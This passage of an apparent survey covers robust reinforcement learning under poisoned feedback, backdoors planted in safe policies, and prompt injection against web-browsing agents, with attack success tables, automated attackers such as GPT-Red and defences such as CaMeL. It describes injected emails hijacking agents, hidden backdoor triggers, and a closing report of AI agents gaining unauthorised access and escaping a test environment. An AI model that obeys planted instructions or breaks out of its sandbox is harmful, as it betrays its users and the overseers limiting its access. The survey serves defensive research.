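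Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy always earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the false ones. In an example with four states, it scored 0.03 under the true rewards, compared with −0.42 for the attacker's policy and 0.34 for the best policy.

This defence works only against attackers who alter the feedback no more than they need to. If the robot expects a margin of at most 0.2 and the attacker creates a gap of 1, the robot detects nothing suspicious and takes the short route every time. The guarantee also covers only reward, not how often the robot falls. When the robot chooses its route by coin toss, it falls on 5% of trips if q = 0.1, which happens to meet the owner's limit, but on 10% if q = 0.2.

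### Losses that grow with the tampering

Other defences assume only that the total amount of tampering, C, is limited, whatever the attacker's motives. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) achieves regret of order √T + C when an adversary corrupts both rewards and transitions. The learner doesn't need to know C because it tries several guesses for it, like Stradi and colleagues' algorithm for safety rules that change.

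One earlier bound for unknown C was of order √T + C². With a million episodes and C = 5,000, that bound is about 25 million, more than the learner could lose, while the new bound is about 6,000, ignoring constants. Some limit on C is necessary, because no learner can guarantee sublinear regret if the adversary can change the transitions without restriction.

The bound is compatible with Rangi and colleagues' result that an attacker can control a learner with about √T interventions, because the two papers count tampering differently. Rangi and colleagues count only actual interventions, whereas Wei and colleagues measure how far the adversary has changed the environment in each episode, including what would have happened if the learner had acted differently. Malware that is ready to interfere on every trip therefore adds to C on every trip, even if it acts on only 2,000 trips in a million.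 C is then of order T, and the bound on regret is too weak to be useful.

In *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, Ye, He and colleagues (2024) count only changes to the steps the agent takes. Their agent learns a model of the transitions and gives less weight to observations from unfamiliar situations, where a single false observation could distort the model most. Its regret is also of order √T + C, and they prove that no method can avoid a loss proportional to C. They assume that the agent knows the rewards and that the adversary can't cause a previously impossible transition. Malware that replaces the robot's actions could break the second assumption.

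The measure of tampering, C, adds up the relative changes in probability. If someone waxes the floor and raises q from 0.02 to 0.2, a fall becomes ten times as likely, so each trip past the stairs adds 9 to C. After about 111 such trips, C reaches 1,000, which is equal to √T for a million trips.

Bounds of this kind have a serious gap for safety. They measure regret in the original environment, because the aim is to find the best policy for that environment despite the tampering. If the robot takes the short route while the floor is waxed, its regret is calculated as if the floor were dry, so the additional falls don't count.

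### Safety limits under poisoned feedback

Few defences so far also guarantee a safety limit. In February 2026, Stradi and colleagues noted that the research they reviewed on corrupted bandits and MDPs relates regret to corruption but leaves out constraints. Their own 2024 work is an exception, proving a bound of order √T + C on positive violation when both rewards and costs can change.

That result concerns costs that really change, but it also limits the harm from false reports of a fixed cost. If the reports are wrong by a total of C, the true violation can exceed the reported one by at most C. Suppose q is 0.2 and a saboteur would hide any fall on 1,000 of a million trips. The short route's expected cost then appears 0.2 too low on each of those trips, so C is 200 and the bound is about 1,200, ignoring constants. If the saboteur hides every fall, C is 200,000 and the bound is useless,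 because a robot that took the short route every time would have a total violation of only 150,000.

An attacker who controls the whole training process can also hide unsafe behaviour in the finished policy. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a user who pays someone else to train a policy or downloads a trained one. The policy contains a backdoor that makes it behave dangerously when a certain trigger appears, though it normally respects the safety limit. In their tests, the trigger was a particular arrangement of objects in the environment, so the attacker didn't need access to the agent's software after deployment.

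Simulated agents had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The table gives averages over 100 episodes for one of the training settings.

| Agent | Reward without trigger | Cost without trigger | Reward with trigger | Cost with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 18.0 | 16.3 | 24.7 | 41.9 |
| Point robot | 15.9 | 22.6 | 21.7 | 45.9 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 25.1 | 19.7 | 34.3 | 27.8 |

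The same arrangement of objects hardly changed the costs of agents without the backdoor. Across all settings, 40 of 45 backdoored policies met the researchers' criteria. Their average cost was within the limit without the trigger and above it with the trigger, and the trigger didn't reduce their reward. Costs varied widely between episodes, so the trigger didn't make every episode unsafe.

An owner who tests such a policy without the trigger would find nothing wrong. Monitoring rewards wouldn't help either, because rewards rise when the backdoor is active, as they can under the observation attacks on safe agents. Guo and colleagues report that existing defences target backdoors that lower an agent's reward, and that none addresses backdoors that raise its safety cost.

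A shield could limit the damage if its data and sensors are trustworthy, because it blocks unsafe actions whatever their cause. Guo and colleagues didn't test one.

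## Web-browsing agents trained against hostile pages

An attacker can target an agent that browses the web simply by publishing a page, whereas poisoning a robot's training requires access to its log, its motors or its supplier. A web-browsing agent is a language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, that operates a browser on a user's behalf. In what security researchers call prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in a web page or an email, hoping that the agent will follow it as if the user had given it.

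OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from the company's tests of its browser agent. A user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead.

### The open web as an environment

The agent is a learned controller, like the policies that steer drones and quadrupeds. The state consists of the open pages, the user's inbox, files and accounts, and much data on remote servers that the agent never sees. The agent observes part of this state as text or screenshots. Its actions are clicks, keystrokes and calls to other programs, and its policy is the language model and the instructions it receives. It earns reward by finishing the user's task. A safety violation occurs when it carries out an attacker's instruction, for example by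 forwarding private messages or spending money.

The agent has learned a lot about websites in general, but nobody can list the states of the web or the probabilities of moving between them. The attacker's power is just as hard to limit. The observation attacks on cars and drones could shift each reading by at most ε, whereas a hostile page can contain any text. The agent also sees the page correctly, so better sensors would not help. It also cannot ignore every instruction on a page, because the user may want it to follow a shop's directions for returning a parcel.

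### Rewards for both sides

Developers can train agents to resist hostile pages. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, plants instructions in simulated web content and uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for recognising them and refusing to follow them. Mistakes at this stage harm nobody, as with robots that practise in a simulator.

This training needs a steady supply of attacks, and OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to produce those too. In its 2025 system, an attacking model tests attacks on a simulated copy of the browser agent and learns from the results. It can see the agent's private reasoning, which gives it an advantage over outside attackers. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because a harmful task may take the agent tens or hundreds of steps, so it is clear only at the end whether the attack has succeeded. When the attacking model finds a new weakness,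 OpenAI trains the agent to resist attacks that exploit it and releases an updated version.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a successor attacker that trains alongside a group of defending models. The attacker is rewarded for causing a genuine failure. A defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it gains nothing by refusing to do anything. The game resembles the one MAGICS uses to train quadrupeds, but there is no theorem on where the training converges.

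GPT-Red found successful attacks on an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. Tests that rely on people alone may therefore now underestimate the danger, although Anthropic wrote when it released Claude Opus 4.5 that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

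OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version. Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. According to OpenAI, the model lost none of its ordinary capabilities and did not become more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

These figures measure resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training examples. They also mostly cover direct injections, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) distinguishes from attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. These indirect attacks are the main danger for a browser agent, and they succeeded more often than direct ones against GPT-5.6. The gap persists in GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect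 ones, according to OpenAI figures reported in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

### Results for browser agents

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures for browsing. Its attacks come from professional testers, and each attack gets ten attempts per scenario. The table compares each model with and without "auto mode", a set of additional safeguards. The July 2026 results come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on tests before release, and the September results come from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. All the models could reason before acting.

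| Test | Model | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios with a success, model alone | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| July | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| September | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |
| September | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| September | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| September | Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |

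The two models differ in more than their training against injections, so the drop from 31.5% to 3.70% doesn't isolate the effect of that training. More capable models aren't always more resistant. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable generally available model in September, but it was easier to attack than Sonnet 5.

The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look for The Decoder's suggestion, made when Opus 5 came out, that the model might have solved prompt injection in browsers. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, the Clopper-Pearson interval would allow attacks to succeed in up to 3.3% of scenarios. They are not, and a real attacker would look for a scenario outside the 110. The testers also developed the September attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and applied them to the newer models without adapting them to the model under test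 or to auto mode.

### An attacker who practises for longer

In Anthropic's coding tests, the success rate of attacks depended heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan, a security company, supplied an automated attacker that learns through reinforcement learning and other methods and had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. It got 200 attempts at each scenario. In September it succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. A new version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and at least once in every scenario. Adding detectors that look for planted instructions in incoming content reduced the rate to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

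Anthropic calls this a stress test, because real attackers usually don't know their target's exact set-up and risk detection if they keep trying. That is a fair reason not to read 90.93% as a forecast. But the model hadn't changed between the two tests, so the low figure for the earlier attacker was a poor guide to how Opus 5 would cope with a better one. Tests in which artificial opponents push quadrupeds have the same weakness.

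The tests also showed that one safeguard made attacks more likely to succeed. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks as if it might involve hacking, a filter passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the browser test, 16% of attempts involved a switch to an older model, and these accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. About 12% of attempts with a switch succeeded, compared with less than 1% of the others. The filter often handed control to a model that was easier to deceive, unlike a robot's safety filter, which hands control to the policy that is best at staying upright.

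With the stronger coding attacker, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 went through the older model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the filter had already removed the most suspicious requests, so the remaining attacks may have been weaker.

### Comparisons across companies

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark built with several developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It uses attacks from public competitions that work on many models, in scenarios that cover coding, tool use and computer use. In the July version, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for GPT-5.5 had been 20.8%, so GPT-5.6 Sol's large gains against GPT-Red hardly carried over to this benchmark.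 OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.5 against earlier versions of GPT-Red, so the comparison doesn't show that such training is useless.

By September the benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Opus 5's figure rose to 4.8%, though its set-up had also changed. Fable 5.1 scored 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. Among other companies' models, the best scored 9.2% for 15 attempts, and most scored between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but the figures come from Anthropic's own reports, and different companies' models may not have had equivalent safeguards.

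The number of attempts matters as much as the model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Some situations must therefore be much harder to attack than others, and an attacker can look for the easy ones. VentureBeat reports a similar difference between settings for Opus 4.6, which withstood all 200 attempts in one coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface, 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards.

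An attacker can also make many attempts at once by sending the same email to many people. At a success rate of 0.1%, an email that reaches the agents of a million users would deceive about 1,000 agents.

Other outside tests confirm that the problem persists in products. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, including Claude's extension for the Chrome browser. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks, attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider covered. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them.

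### A success rate without a stated set

For browser agents, nobody has defined a set of pages and attackers over which the attack success rate must stay low. By contrast, the theorem behind a robust shield holds for specified transition probabilities, and the drone's safe set assumes a bound on the disturbance. Even the loosest bounds for false sensor readings assume a maximum error size. A browser agent's developer can report only how often certain attacks worked in certain scenarios, and Anthropic itself warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

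OpenAI and Anthropic don't claim that their browser agents are immune to prompt injection. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees difficult. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment, and added that "no browser agent is immune". Both companies' newer models do better. OpenAI, for example, describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. These improvements lower the measured rate of successful attacks but don't guarantee that an attack will fail.

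### Limits outside the model

Because the model might still be deceived, developers also restrict what it can do. Anthropic's auto mode checks incoming content for planted instructions and blocks actions that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both defenses. Auto mode resembles a shield, but it relies on fallible detectors instead of a model of the environment.

Some simpler limits don't depend on recognising an attack. OpenAI advises people to use its browser agent while logged out whenever a task allows it, because an agent without access to an inbox can't forward the emails in it, though it can't answer them either. The agent also asks the user to confirm purchases and outgoing messages, which interrupts the work and protects only users who check what they are approving.

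*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) tests a stricter approach, a system called CaMeL. One language model turns the user's request into a program before the system reads any outside content. A second model, which can't take actions, extracts information from pages and emails. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any action that breaks a fixed rule, such as sending a private file to a stranger. A planted instruction therefore can't add steps to the program. CaMeL completed 77% of office-type tasks in a benchmark, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

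Those seven percentage points are a small loss, but the guarantee depends on how good the rules are, and a hostile page can still put false information into a summary. The approach is also harder to apply to open-ended browsing, where the agent often must read one page before deciding what to do next. FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists among Microsoft's defences, also tracks where information comes from.

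Agents can also undermine existing browser protections. Since 1995, a rule called the same-origin policy has largely kept websites from reading each other's data. An agent that works across several sites for its user can carry data between them. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents, and in four, an instruction on one page could make the agent read data from another site, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).

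### Harm without an attacker

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. It also recounts how several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an evaluation organisation, investigated the OpenAI agents in August 2026. No attacker had planted instructions for these agents, so resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the break-in.
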